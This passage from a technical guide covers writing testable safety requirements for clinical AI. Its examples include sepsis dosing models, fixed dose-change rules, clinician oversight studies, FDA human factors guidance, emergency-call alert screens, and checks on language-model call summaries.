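| Clinicians | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| First model | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Revised model | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

The first model produced sudden changes in more than 12 times as many patients as the clinicians did, even though its developers considered R1 to R5 satisfied. Those five lower-level requirements were therefore not enough to ensure that the model met R0, the requirement above them, and only a direct test of R0 showed this.

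The team made two changes. They gave the model an extra input, the change in dose relative to the previous one, and they added a penalty to the cost function:

λ × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

Here *V* is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ is the penalty's weight. A change of 0.85 exceeds the limit by 0.10 and adds a penalty of 0.10λ, while a change of 0.74 adds no penalty. After retraining, the share of patients with a sudden change fell to 8%.

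#### Was 8% close to clinician practice?

Jia and colleagues concluded that the revised model met R0, citing a 77.5% reduction from the first model. But the standard in R0 is clinicians, and the revised model produced sudden changes in nearly three times as many patients as they did. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 2.2% to 3.6% for the clinicians and 6.8% to 9.1% for the revised model.

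The team set no acceptance criterion for R0 before the test, so nobody can say that the model failed it either. If R0 had allowed the model's share to exceed the clinicians' share by at most one percentage point, the revised model would have failed, because its share was five points higher. It would have passed only if the limit had been at least five points, and few clinicians would call a gap that large "close".

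The 0.75 threshold also misses some large jumps. The model recommends one of five dose bands, which the study represents by their median values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 mcg/kg/min. Only a jump between the lowest and highest bands exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 multiplies the dose by almost 20, but it is neither counted nor penalised because the difference is only 0.746. Training could therefore reduce the number of counted jumps while leaving others that are nearly as large. A requirement that the dose move by at most two bands at a time would prohibit both kinds of jump.

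The four-hour steps, on the other hand, may make the gap between the model and the clinicians look smaller than it is. A nurse who raises a dose gradually over four hours may leave a record that looks like one large jump, so some of the clinicians' 60 sudden changes may have been gradual. Measuring the improvement on new patients, rather than on the same 2,160 used to find the problem, would have given stronger evidence.

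The revised model gave steadier doses, but its estimated reward was only 0.91 points above the clinicians', compared with 3.74 for the first model. These estimates come from a statistical model of how patients would have responded to other doses, so they are weak evidence about real survival. They do show that someone has to decide how much expected benefit to give up for steadier doses, a choice Jia presents as a balance of risk and benefit.

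#### Causes that nobody wrote a requirement for

Jia and colleagues state that interface design should deal with causes 15 to 19, the errors in the data entering the model, but they list no requirements for these causes. The full analysis in Jia's thesis recommends good practice in systems engineering, software engineering and interface design, but leaves the details out of scope, so testers cannot use the recommendation to pass or fail a product.

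These causes can lead to unsafe recommendations however well the model is built. For example, a lactate level of 2 millimoles per litre is the same as 18 milligrams per decilitre. If someone enters 18 in a field that expects millimoles, the patient appears to be in extreme shock, and a model that satisfies R1 to R5 may recommend a sudden increase. An interface could flag an implausible value, but it cannot correct a plausible but wrong laboratory result. Some of the five causes therefore have to be addressed in the laboratory or the hospital's records system, and each needs an owner and a test.

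The control for the risk that doctors accept a sharp change has a similar weakness. The team ranked the patient features that most influenced the revised model to help doctors judge its advice. The ranking covers only whether the model recommends a vasopressor and ignores the dose, so it cannot help a doctor recognise a sudden change.

### Four situations in which a dose is clearly dangerous

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the sepsis system AI Clinician. They asked expert clinicians which decisions would be dangerous whatever the right dose was, and identified four situations in which a patient gets far too little or too much of a drug. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

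| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | How often clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 3% |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
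| Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, and high central venous pressure | The maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians in three of the situations, and the difference in the low central venous pressure situation was not statistically significant. Varying an uncertain cut-off is good practice because it shows whether a result depends on the value chosen.

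The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions out of 984,269. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. (The clinicians' counts for the four situations add up to 22,489, so either some decisions fit two situations or one of the figures contains a misprint.)

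The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but it still recommended almost 19,000 decisions that Festor and colleagues describe as "obviously" dangerous. They set no acceptable number in advance. They also counted these decisions in the model's training data, which is usually an easier test than new patients.

Festor and colleagues argue that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the model's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with zero for the clinicians. But the scoring system used to calculate the 90 includes the new penalties, while the one used for the 99.5 does not. As they acknowledge, the penalties alone would be expected to lower the value. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much survival benefit the model lost, if any.

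### When the benchmark breaks the rule

Clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid in 53.7% of the cases of very low blood pressure. If the only requirement were that the model do no worse than clinicians, a model could meet it while leaving half of these patients untreated.

The clinicians may have made mistakes, perhaps because they were short of time or staff, or they may have known something the database does not contain. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, low lactate and no sedation, who may have been well enough to tolerate it. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but they believe some dying patients remained in the data. High pressure can also have legitimate reasons. For example, doctors raise it with vasopressors after some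 kinds of brain haemorrhage.

The missing context can also bias what the model learns. If doctors leave low pressure untreated mainly in patients who are otherwise fairly well, many of those patients will survive, and the records will make doing nothing look like a good treatment. The 30-point penalty then has to outweigh this apparent benefit, which may not be real.

A team could ask specialists to read the full notes of a random sample of the 15,630 untreated cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they reviewed 200 and judged the decision not to treat justified in 120. The rule would need an exception for such patients, and the clinicians' true error rate would be about 21% instead of 54%. Without such a review, a model may appear better than clinicians only because it follows a rule that they had good reason to break.

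Clinicians also differ from one another. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The share of patients who received it ranged from 20% in one American data set to almost half in another. A requirement to stay close to clinician practice therefore has to specify which clinicians it refers to.

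### Four ways to specify without a right answer

The next table gives a sample requirement for each approach. The numbers are invented, apart from the fluid limits, which come from Festor and colleagues.

| Basis | Sample requirement for a sepsis model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | The system never recommends more than 240 ml of fluid an hour for a patient with over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure. | It covers only the dangers that someone listed |
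| Comparison with clinicians | The share of patients with a sudden dose change is at most one percentage point above the share under clinicians at the same hospital. | It can copy clinicians' errors and block improvements |
| Expert panel | Four out of five specialists, who do not know the source, judge at least 95% of 300 recommendations acceptable. | The experts may share the same habits, and see only what the record contains |
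| Patient outcomes | In a randomised trial, patients whose doctors see the advice spend no fewer days alive and out of hospital. | The answer comes late and needs many patients |

#### Forbidden actions

Clinicians who disagree about the best dose can often still agree that a particular dose is dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes six simulated sepsis cases that researchers first piloted with other doctors, finding 93% agreement with their own ratings of safe and unsafe advice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors came from a single research group, so agreement would probably be lower for borderline doses.

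Agreement is harder to reach when someone has to choose a number. For sepsis models trained with a safety limit on blood lactate, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at 4.0 millimoles per litre, while *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets it at 8.5. Lactate is also poorly suited to a prohibition because it describes the patient's condition, and a patient may arrive with a level of 5 before the model has recommended anything. A dose limit, such as the benchmark's limit on vasopressors, applies to something the model controls.

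It helps to set the limit for unsafe behaviour well outside the range that doctors argue about. The 2026 guidelines lowered the target for mean blood pressure in older patients to 60–65, according to CHEST Physician. A rule that classed any untreated pressure below 65 as unsafe would now forbid accepted care for those patients, whereas Festor and colleagues' limit of 55 does not. However, a cautious limit leaves many poor decisions unrestricted. For instance, Festor and colleagues' list of unsafe decisions does not yet cover giving large amounts of fluid quickly to patients with heart failure.

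#### Comparison with clinicians

Requiring a model to stay close to clinician practice can block a better treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues' model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%, so the model would fail such a requirement. Yet the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the model's advice, after adjustment for differences between patients.

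That association is too weak to settle who was right. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. Nobody had tested the advice on new patients. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. The Society of Critical Care Medicine argues in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* that the severity of shock affects outcomes more than any fixed time for starting the drug.

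Comparing the model with clinicians therefore works best for harms that everyone wants to avoid, such as sudden dose changes. A large difference between the model's dose and the clinicians' dose is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show by itself which is wrong.

#### Expert panels

A panel can judge the many recommendations that are neither forbidden nor identical to what the doctor did. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of a system that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung injury. It addresses the problem that hospitals often want some sign that advice works before they try it, but early research can rarely provide one.

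If experts cannot tell a model's advice from a colleague's, the advice is at least plausible, but it may still be wrong in a way that is common among doctors. A panel also needs a rule for disagreement. The sample requirement accepts a recommendation when four of five specialists find it acceptable, so more than one dose can be accepted. Requiring all five specialists to choose the same dose would be much stricter.

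#### Patient outcomes

Patients care about survival, but one patient's survival cannot show whether a particular dose was right. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that septic patients can do badly even after optimal decisions. Judging doses by outcomes requires a fair comparison across many patients, which usually means a randomised trial.

Some developers still use survival as the only goal of training. The model in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) gains one point if the patient survives, loses one if not, and receives no other reward. That reward does not rule out a dangerous jump in the dose if the records suggest that the patient will survive it.

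A good average outcome can also hide poor outcomes among the patients for whom advice matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, where other illnesses and conflicting information make the choice difficult. An outcome requirement should therefore set a separate minimum for complex cases.

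Models that advise on sepsis treatment have so far been tested mostly on past records and simulated patients. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, states that these models still need prospective evaluation, meaning tests on patients during treatment, before hospitals deploy them. Until such trials exist, a developer has to rely on the other three approaches. It makes sense to combine them by prohibiting extreme doses, comparing the model with clinicians on known harms, and having a panel judge the rest.

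### Training a limit into the model or enforcing it outside

Both British studies trained the model to avoid unsafe doses by penalising them, which discourages those doses but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the model gains 100 points for survival and loses 100 for death. Raising a patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points is then worth 30 points, so a model with a 30-point penalty would still recommend an unsafe dose whenever it estimated a larger gain in survival. That estimate may be wrong for the reasons already described, and a reviewer can't find the safety limit anywhere in the trained model.

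The alternative is a fixed rule in the software between the model and the screen. Festor and colleagues say a safety constraint can either stop an action that would lead to an unsafe state or correct the situation afterwards. If the model recommended a sudden dose change above a set limit, the software could withhold the recommendation and tell the doctor why. A tester could check that it never shows a change above the limit by trying a few doses on either side, as with an infusion pump.

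Replacing the model's recommendation with the largest permitted dose is riskier than withholding it. The doctor would see a dose that neither the model nor any clinician had chosen, and might mistake it for considered advice.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks, because some patients deteriorate so quickly that they need a large increase. This may explain some of the 60 sudden changes clinicians made. A doctor can still order the increase if the software only advises, but the rule could delay treatment if the software controls a pump directly. In that case, staff would need a quick way to override it.

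A rule can also fail together with the model if both use the same faulty data. A false blood pressure reading could cause the model to make a dangerous recommendation and the rule to accept it. A limit on dose changes is less vulnerable because it uses only the previous dose and the new one.

Training and fixed rules work better together than either does alone. With a fixed rule but no retraining, Jia and colleagues' first model would have had at least one recommendation blocked for 35% of patients, and doctors might soon have stopped consulting it. The retrained model would have reduced that to 8%. A team could therefore write two requirements, again with invented numbers:

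- The software never displays a recommendation that changes the vasopressor dose by more than two bands.
- The model proposes such a change for at most 3% of patients in a test set that the developers have not used before.

The first protects the patient and the second keeps the system useful. The number of recommendations blocked during use is also worth recording, because a rise may be an early sign of a problem with the model or its data.

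#### The doctor as the last limit

In both studies the doctor could reject the model's advice, which added a safeguard outside the model. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this safeguard works in a study of 38 intensive care doctors. Each doctor treated six simulated patients and received advice presented as coming from an AI system. For two of the patients, the researchers had written advice recommending a dangerously high or low dose.

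The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The researchers note that the extreme doses may have made the unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in practice.

Unsafe advice should be much rarer in a real product than in the simulation. If 1.9% of recommendations were unsafe, as with the retrained AI Clinician, 1,000 recommendations would include 19 unsafe ones. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 16 of those and let three through. They would also stop about 284 of the 981 safe ones, so only about one in 20 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. They might stop many of the others because several doses are defensible. A service therefore could not measure how often the model gives unsafe advice by counting the recommendations doctors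 stop.

Doctors' judgement is more valuable where no fixed rule applies. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions with imperfect AI advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have given 31.8%. Fixed rules can't correct advice in this way because the right correction depends on the details of the case, but they can guard against extreme doses, so that a patient's safety does not depend on a doctor noticing every one.

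## Writing testable requirements for the user interface

Software can withhold an extreme dose, but doctors and call handlers must catch the errors that no fixed rule covers. How many they catch depends partly on what the screen shows, when it shows it and how easily they can disagree with it. An interface requirement states these factors in terms a tester can count.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that analyses a medical image and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to confirm. It excludes faults in the data and the algorithm, so it covers only the interaction between the clinician and the software.

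### From an unsafe action to an element on the screen

Hagiwara and colleagues start their analysis from four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses, and loss of clinicians' trust in the system. They name five hazards that could lead to these losses and write a constraint for each hazard.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The clinician relies too heavily on the system | The clinician must not rely too heavily on it |
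| The clinician is averse to algorithms | The clinician must avoid this aversion |
| The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | Explanations must be consistent and clear |
| Communication between clinician and system breaks down | Communication must be seamless and clear |
| The clinician's understanding does not match the output | The understanding must align with the output |

Each constraint restates its hazard with "must" or "must not". This is normal at the start of an STPA, but nobody can test a screen against such a constraint. Treating lost trust as a loss is also questionable, because clinicians should trust a model less if it gets worse, and an interface that kept their trust high would then be dangerous.

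Hagiwara and colleagues then found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. In one of the unsafe actions, the clinician does not adequately review the system's diagnosis. The matching design guideline is to encourage critical evaluation and appropriate reliance. The prototype applies it by showing prompts to reflect and reminders to verify on the screen.

A reviewer can therefore trace a prompt back to the hazard of over-reliance, but cannot link it to a test, because the guideline does not specify how many wrong diagnoses clinicians must catch when the prompt is on the screen. Clinicians might dismiss the prompt 50 times a day without reading it.

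#### A test of explanations without clinicians

The prototype also displays an agreement score. Hagiwara and colleagues reason that clinicians should take more care when two techniques for explaining a model's output disagree about the same diagnosis. They tested this idea on 40 images of moles and melanomas, using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

They first compared two techniques that mark the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. The overlap score, which is the area marked by both techniques divided by the area marked by either, averaged 0.13. They also compared two techniques that rate the influence of broader visual concepts. The similarity between those ratings averaged 0.70, where 1 means the same pattern of ratings. They treat scores of 0.5 or more as high agreement and 0.4 or less as low.

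The overlap scores had a variance of 0.01, so at least four in five images must have scored below 0.4. A warning that appears on most images gives clinicians little information, and they would probably learn to ignore it. In the study's example, the model confidently classifies an unusual mole as a melanoma, and Hagiwara and colleagues describe the agreement score of 0.363 as relatively low. If this is the same overlap measure, the score is almost three times the average, so the explanations agreed unusually well on an image the model misclassified.

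The study does not report whether low agreement was generally associated with wrong diagnoses, which a developer would need to know before displaying the score. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can agree with one another and all reflect the same mistake.

No clinicians took part, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would notice the score, understand it or change a decision because of it. Hagiwara and colleagues plan user studies and warn that clinicians may rely on the prototype's short summaries, which a language model writes, without looking at the explanations underneath.

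### Turning trust and reliance into tasks

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* uses the term "soft constraints" for properties such as trust. Sensitivity can be measured numerically, but the criteria for trust may be largely qualitative, and its meaning depends on who defines it and for which user. The NHS therefore wants engineers, clinicians and safety specialists to agree on these requirements during the first two stages of AMLAS. In Stage 2, a team can add them to the performance and robustness requirements.

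FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, notes that appropriate information about a device can more than double people's willingness to use it, but patients are safer only if clinicians follow the device when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong. Testers can measure both by giving clinicians simulated cases in which the testers know the right answer and have planted errors in some of the model's outputs. A questionnaire could measure clinicians' trust but would not show whether it was deserved.

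The next table turns each of the five constraints into a task. The criteria are invented.

| Constraint | Task in simulated use | Sample acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| No excessive reliance | Diagnose a case, then see a wrong answer from the model | Clinicians who were right at first stay right in at least 90% of cases |
| No aversion to algorithms | Diagnose a case, then see a correct answer from the model | Clinicians who were wrong at first correct themselves in at least 50% of cases |
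| Clear explanations | Name the finding that the model relied on most | At least 90% of answers are correct, including for wrong diagnoses |
| Clear communication | Say whether the model has finished, abstained or failed | At least 95% of answers are correct within 5 seconds |
| Matching understanding | Estimate how many of 100 patients with this result have the disease | At least 80% of estimates are within 10 of the true number |

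The criteria for reliance and aversion have to be applied together, because clinicians who ignored the model completely would meet the reliance criterion, and those who always followed its output would meet the aversion criterion.

Suppose that clinicians diagnose 100 cases and the model is wrong in 40 of them. In those 40, the clinicians are right at first in 30 but switch to a wrong answer in six of those after seeing the model's. In the other 60, they are wrong at first in 20 and correct themselves in 12. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but they stay right in only 24 of the 30 cases that test reliance (80%), which is below the 90% limit. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and approve the screen. If the six were patients sent home with melanoma and the 12 were patients spared the removal of a harmless mole, the screen would do more harm than good despite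 the higher accuracy.

The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, unlike the extreme doses in the intensive care simulation described earlier. A tester can reuse errors the model made on past cases.

The frequency of missed arrests is harder to imitate. In Copenhagen, the model missed an arrest about once in every thousand calls, and no simulation can run long enough to reproduce that rate. The acceptance criterion should therefore leave a margin for handlers being less alert in practice than in the test.

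### What the FDA asks for

The FDA expects manufacturers to do a use-related risk analysis to decide which tasks need testing. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) shows the analysis as a table. Each row lists a user's task, the possible errors, the hazardous situation and harm that could follow, the severity of that harm, the risk control, and the test of that control. The manufacturer also marks whether the task is critical, meaning that doing it wrongly or not at all could seriously harm someone.

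The next table gives a shortened example for the emergency call. All three tasks are critical.

| User task | Possible error | Control | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an alert | The handler dismisses a correct alert | The alert includes the next question to ask | Simulated arrests that other handlers missed |
| Assess a call without an alert | The handler takes the silence as reassurance | The screen never reports "no cardiac arrest" | Simulated arrests that the model misses |
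| Set the alert threshold | A manager enters the wrong value | A second person confirms it, and the screen displays it | Managers set the threshold from written instructions |

The manager belongs in the table because the FDA, in its 2025 draft, counts administrators, installers and maintenance staff as users. The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain who may change settings such as alert thresholds, and how users can tell which setting is active. A wrong threshold would affect every call, not just one as a handler's mistake does.

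#### The final guidance of May 2026

The FDA published its final guidance on human factors information on 29 May 2026 and began applying it on 1 August. It covers how much of this work a manufacturer should submit when applying to sell a device. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally binding. The manufacturer answers up to four questions:

- Is this a change to an existing device?
- If so, does it affect the interface, the users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labelling?
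- Are there critical tasks or, for a changed device, new or affected ones?
- Given the interface's history and complexity and the existing controls, should the FDA see test data?

The answers lead to one of three categories. A manufacturer in category 1 submits a short summary, one in category 2 explains why the FDA does not need test data, and one in category 3 submits a full report with a test of the final design. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) identifies the question about history and complexity as the main change from the 2022 draft, which put every new device with a critical task in category 3. Lenz still expects that more devices than before may need a user study, because the FDA's application form now asks every manufacturer to choose a category.

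In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract and leaves the interface unchanged. Fiala and Maiorana put this in category 1, so the FDA receives only a summary. This is awkward for learned components because users respond to a model's errors as well as to its interface. If the new version raises twice as many false alarms, clinicians may start to dismiss its marks, and if it hardly ever errs, they may stop checking. In either case, the old user study would no longer describe how people use the product.

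The FDA's categories determine only what a manufacturer submits. Fiala confirms in the transcript of the FDA briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) that they do not determine how the manufacturer should design or test the device. A careful team would repeat its planted-error test after any update that changes the model's error rates, even if the FDA never asks for the results.

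In 2026, the FDA also revised its older guidance on how to carry out human factors work. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the core expectations did not change, and they still include testing with representatives of each distinct group of users. For the emergency call, results may need to be reported separately for newly trained and experienced handlers, because less experienced people were more easily misled in the mammography experiment.

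#### The draft on AI-enabled devices

In the 2025 draft, the user interface includes everything users see, hear and touch, as well as alarms, labelling and training. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the risks of missing or misunderstood information, and to show that users can find the information and apply it in a real clinical decision. It expects misinterpretation to be more likely when users have little training in reading a model's output or must act urgently, and both may be true of a call handler. It also cautions that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

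The draft was not yet final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA listed finishing the draft among its top priorities for the following 12 months. Manufacturers can use the draft as a sign of what reviewers will ask, but the wording may change.

### Choices about what the screen shows

#### The clinician's judgement first, or the model's

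The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggested rating along with the image. Requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's might reduce over-reliance. Jia and colleagues designed their sepsis pathway this way. Recording the clinician's judgement first also lets a tester see every case in which a clinician abandons a right answer, as in the example with 100 diagnoses.

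The mammography experiment did not compare the two orders, so it can't show whether this order also reduces over-reliance. A doctor who has already written down a dose may defend it against better advice. A team that chooses this order should therefore test for both effects.

Holding the alert back until the handler has entered a judgement is unsuitable for emergency calls, because the delay would use up the alert's short lead over the handler's own recognition of the arrest. The service can protect handlers' own judgement in other ways, such as practice calls without alerts.

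#### Wording and timing of alerts

A fictional example in the FDA's draft shows how wording can overstate a result. The software analyses heart recordings for "Disease X". Its positive message begins "Presence of Disease X" and then advises further evaluation, but only 56% of positive results are correct. That percentage applies when 20% of the people tested have the disease. If 2% had it, fewer than one in ten positive results would be correct.

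If a cardiac arrest alert is right one time in three, its wording should show that the arrest is only possible and give the handler a question to ask, for example "Possible cardiac arrest: is the patient breathing normally?" Testers can compare this wording with one that states the arrest as a fact by measuring, in simulated calls, how many correct alerts handlers act on and how much time they lose to false ones.

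The FDA advises designers to ask what else users might be doing when the information arrives. A handler who has started CPR instructions is counting compressions with the caller, so a fixed rule should block any alert from then on. When a handler dismisses an alert that came too early, the software could repeat it once if the score keeps rising. But some repeated alerts will be false alarms, so the team has to count the extra time they take against the limit on delays.

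#### Uncertainty

A percentage on the screen is helpful only if the model is well calibrated. If nobody has checked the calibration, a display of "73%" could look precise and still be wrong. The melanoma example from Hagiwara and colleagues had the same weakness, since the model was highly confident in a wrong diagnosis. They also concede that showing confidence and agreement side by side may add to clinicians' mental load.

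A service could instead show a figure from its own records, such as "about 1 in 3 of these alerts is a cardiac arrest". It would have to update the figure whenever the threshold changed. A tester can check whether handlers understand the figure by asking how many of the next 30 alerts they expect to be cardiac arrests. The FDA's risk analysis format allows for questions like this, which it calls knowledge tasks.

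#### Explanations

The FDA warns in its draft that explanations can "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design and validate them for those users. An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing, so the test must include explanations of wrong outputs. One group of users sees the outputs alone, and another sees them with explanations. A suitable requirement is that the group with explanations accepts no more of the wrong outputs than the group without.

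A call handler has time to read a few words at most during an emergency call, so the most useful explanation may be the phrase that raised the score. If the alert shows "not breathing" and the handler heard the caller say "now breathing", the handler can dismiss the alert at once. This helps only with false alerts, because there is no alert to explain when the model misses a cardiac arrest.

#### Wrong patient or wrong unit

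Jia and colleagues left the handling of errors in incoming data to interface design but wrote no requirements for it. Software can enforce many such requirements with fixed rules, so a tester can demand that every trial succeed.

A user might enter a lactate level of 18 from a laboratory report in milligrams per decilitre into a field that expects millimoles per litre. A range limit may not catch the error, since 18 millimoles per litre is possible in a very sick patient. It would be better to require the software to prompt the user to confirm the unit when a value is about nine times the previous one, because nine is the conversion factor between the units. It would be safer still for the software to import the unit with the value and reject any value without one.

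Such rules can't detect some mismatches. In the FDA's example, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field called "sex", but one uses it for sex at birth and the other for the patient's own description. Someone has to compare the definitions when the hospital installs the software.

To guard against patient mix-ups, the software can compare the identifier attached to the model's output with the one on the open record, and withhold the output if they differ. A tester could feed in 50 mismatched pairs and fail the software if it displays the output for any of them. This check won't help a doctor who has opened the wrong patient's record, because the two identifiers will match. The screen therefore needs to show the patient's name and age beside the recommendation, and testers can plant a wrong record to see whether doctors notice.

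#### Disagreeing with the model

The doctors in the intensive care simulation rejected some safe advice as well as unsafe advice, so making a model easier to override can help users reject bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. If handlers have to type a reason before they can dismiss an alert, some will obey it to save time and others will type anything. They may dismiss alerts by reflex if it takes only a single tap.

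A compromise is to offer two or three reasons as buttons, such as "breathing normally" and "awake and talking", and collect any details after the call. The requirement could be that handlers dismiss an alert within 3 seconds without losing their place in the script, and that the reason they choose matches the recording in at least 90% of cases. The developer would learn from the reasons which situations cause false alerts. The developer would also see from the record the aversion that Hagiwara and colleagues list as a hazard, for example if one handler dismissed every alert within a second.

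#### When the model abstains or fails

The fictional Disease X software shows an error message when a heart recording fails its quality checks, but the message gives no advice on what to do next. The message for a negative result, by contrast, tells the user to apply clinical judgement. A busy user could treat the missing result as a normal one.

The FDA also warns that quality checks may reject difficult cases as well as poor recordings, so patients without a result may be harder to diagnose than average. The message should therefore tell the user to carry out the full usual assessment.

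The emergency-call screen needs four distinct states: listening, alert, unable to assess this call, and switched off. "Listening" is a better label than "no cardiac arrest detected" because it doesn't describe the patient's condition. A tester can freeze a simulated call at a random moment, cover the screen and ask the handler which state it was showing.

### Four requirements for the emergency-call screen

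The requirements below follow from the earlier allocation between the model, the interface and the handlers. The numbers are again invented. In each simulated call, an actor plays the caller and follows a real recording, because a recording alone can't answer a handler's questions.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test and acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers ignore correct alerts | When a correct alert appears in an arrest that the original handler missed, the handler starts CPR instructions within 30 seconds in at least 80% of cases | At least 87 of 100 responses succeed |
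| Silence reassures handlers | When the model misses an arrest that the original handler recognised, handlers with the screen recognise it at least nine-tenths as often as handlers without it | With about 125 responses in each group, the lower 95% confidence limit of the ratio is at least 0.9 |
| False alerts delay other patients | A false alert lengthens a call by at most 10 seconds on average | Different handlers take the same calls with and without the alert, and the upper 95% confidence limit is at most 10 seconds |
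| Handlers don't know that the model has stopped | The screen shows a fault within 5 seconds, and handlers know the model's state at least 95% of the time | All 50 planted faults appear in time, and handlers name the right state in at least 99 of 100 freezes |

The requirement on correct alerts counts CPR instructions, not acknowledgements, because a handler can acknowledge an alert and still fail to recognise the arrest. The pass mark is 87 because a screen with a true success rate of exactly 80% would reach it less than 5% of the time.

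That calculation treats the 100 responses as independent. They are not independent if 20 handlers give five responses each and some handlers are much more inclined to heed alerts than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between responses from the same handler, the 100 responses contain about as much information as 56 independent ones. Recruiting more handlers and giving each of them fewer calls is therefore better.

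The requirement on silence covers only those arrests missed by the model that the original handler recognised, because these are the ones that false reassurance can turn into misses. The requirement in the original allocation covered every arrest the model misses. Handlers working alone would recognise only 40% of those, so the limit would be nine-tenths of that, or 36%. A test would need about 1,700 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of passing a screen that does no harm, because in most of the calls the handler would miss the arrest with or without the model. With the narrower requirement, if other handlers working alone recognise 90% of the arrests, the limit is 81% and about 125 responses in each group are enough.

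Meeting the requirements on correct alerts can make those on false alerts harder to meet. A louder alert, or one that covers part of the script, may get more handlers to act on it but also delay them longer when it is false. The same version of the screen therefore has to pass all four tests. If the team rewords the alert after failing one test, it has to repeat all four.

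## Writing requirements for models that generate text

The cardiac arrest model produces a score, and a tester can check each alert against a registry. Other clinical software produces text, such as a consultation note, a summary of a patient's record or advice on treatment. Suppose the ambulance service adds a language model that summarises each emergency call for the crew travelling to the patient. Two good summaries of the same call may share few sentences, so a tester can't mark one wrong just because it differs from the other. Some errors, such as misspelling a neighbour's name, are harmless, but leaving out a severe penicillin allergy could kill the patient. Nothing on the screen marks the errors, so somebody has to find them by reading.

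### Turning a text into claims that testers can check

One way to check a summary is to split it into claims that are each true or false of the call. For example, "He collapsed at 14:10, takes warfarin and is not breathing" contains three claims. Clinicians who have heard the recording mark the false ones. This finds false statements but not omissions. To find omissions, before reading the summary the clinicians list the facts from the call that a crew would need, then check that each one appears in it.

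| Error | Example from a crew summary | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | "Has a pacemaker", which nobody mentioned, or "left leg" when the caller said right | Every claim in the summary |
| Omitted | The penicillin allergy is missing | Every fact on the clinicians' list |
| Wrong patient | "Diabetic", when the caller was talking about herself | Every claim in the summary |
| Wrong certainty | "Took an overdose", when the caller had only seen an empty packet | Every claim in the summary |

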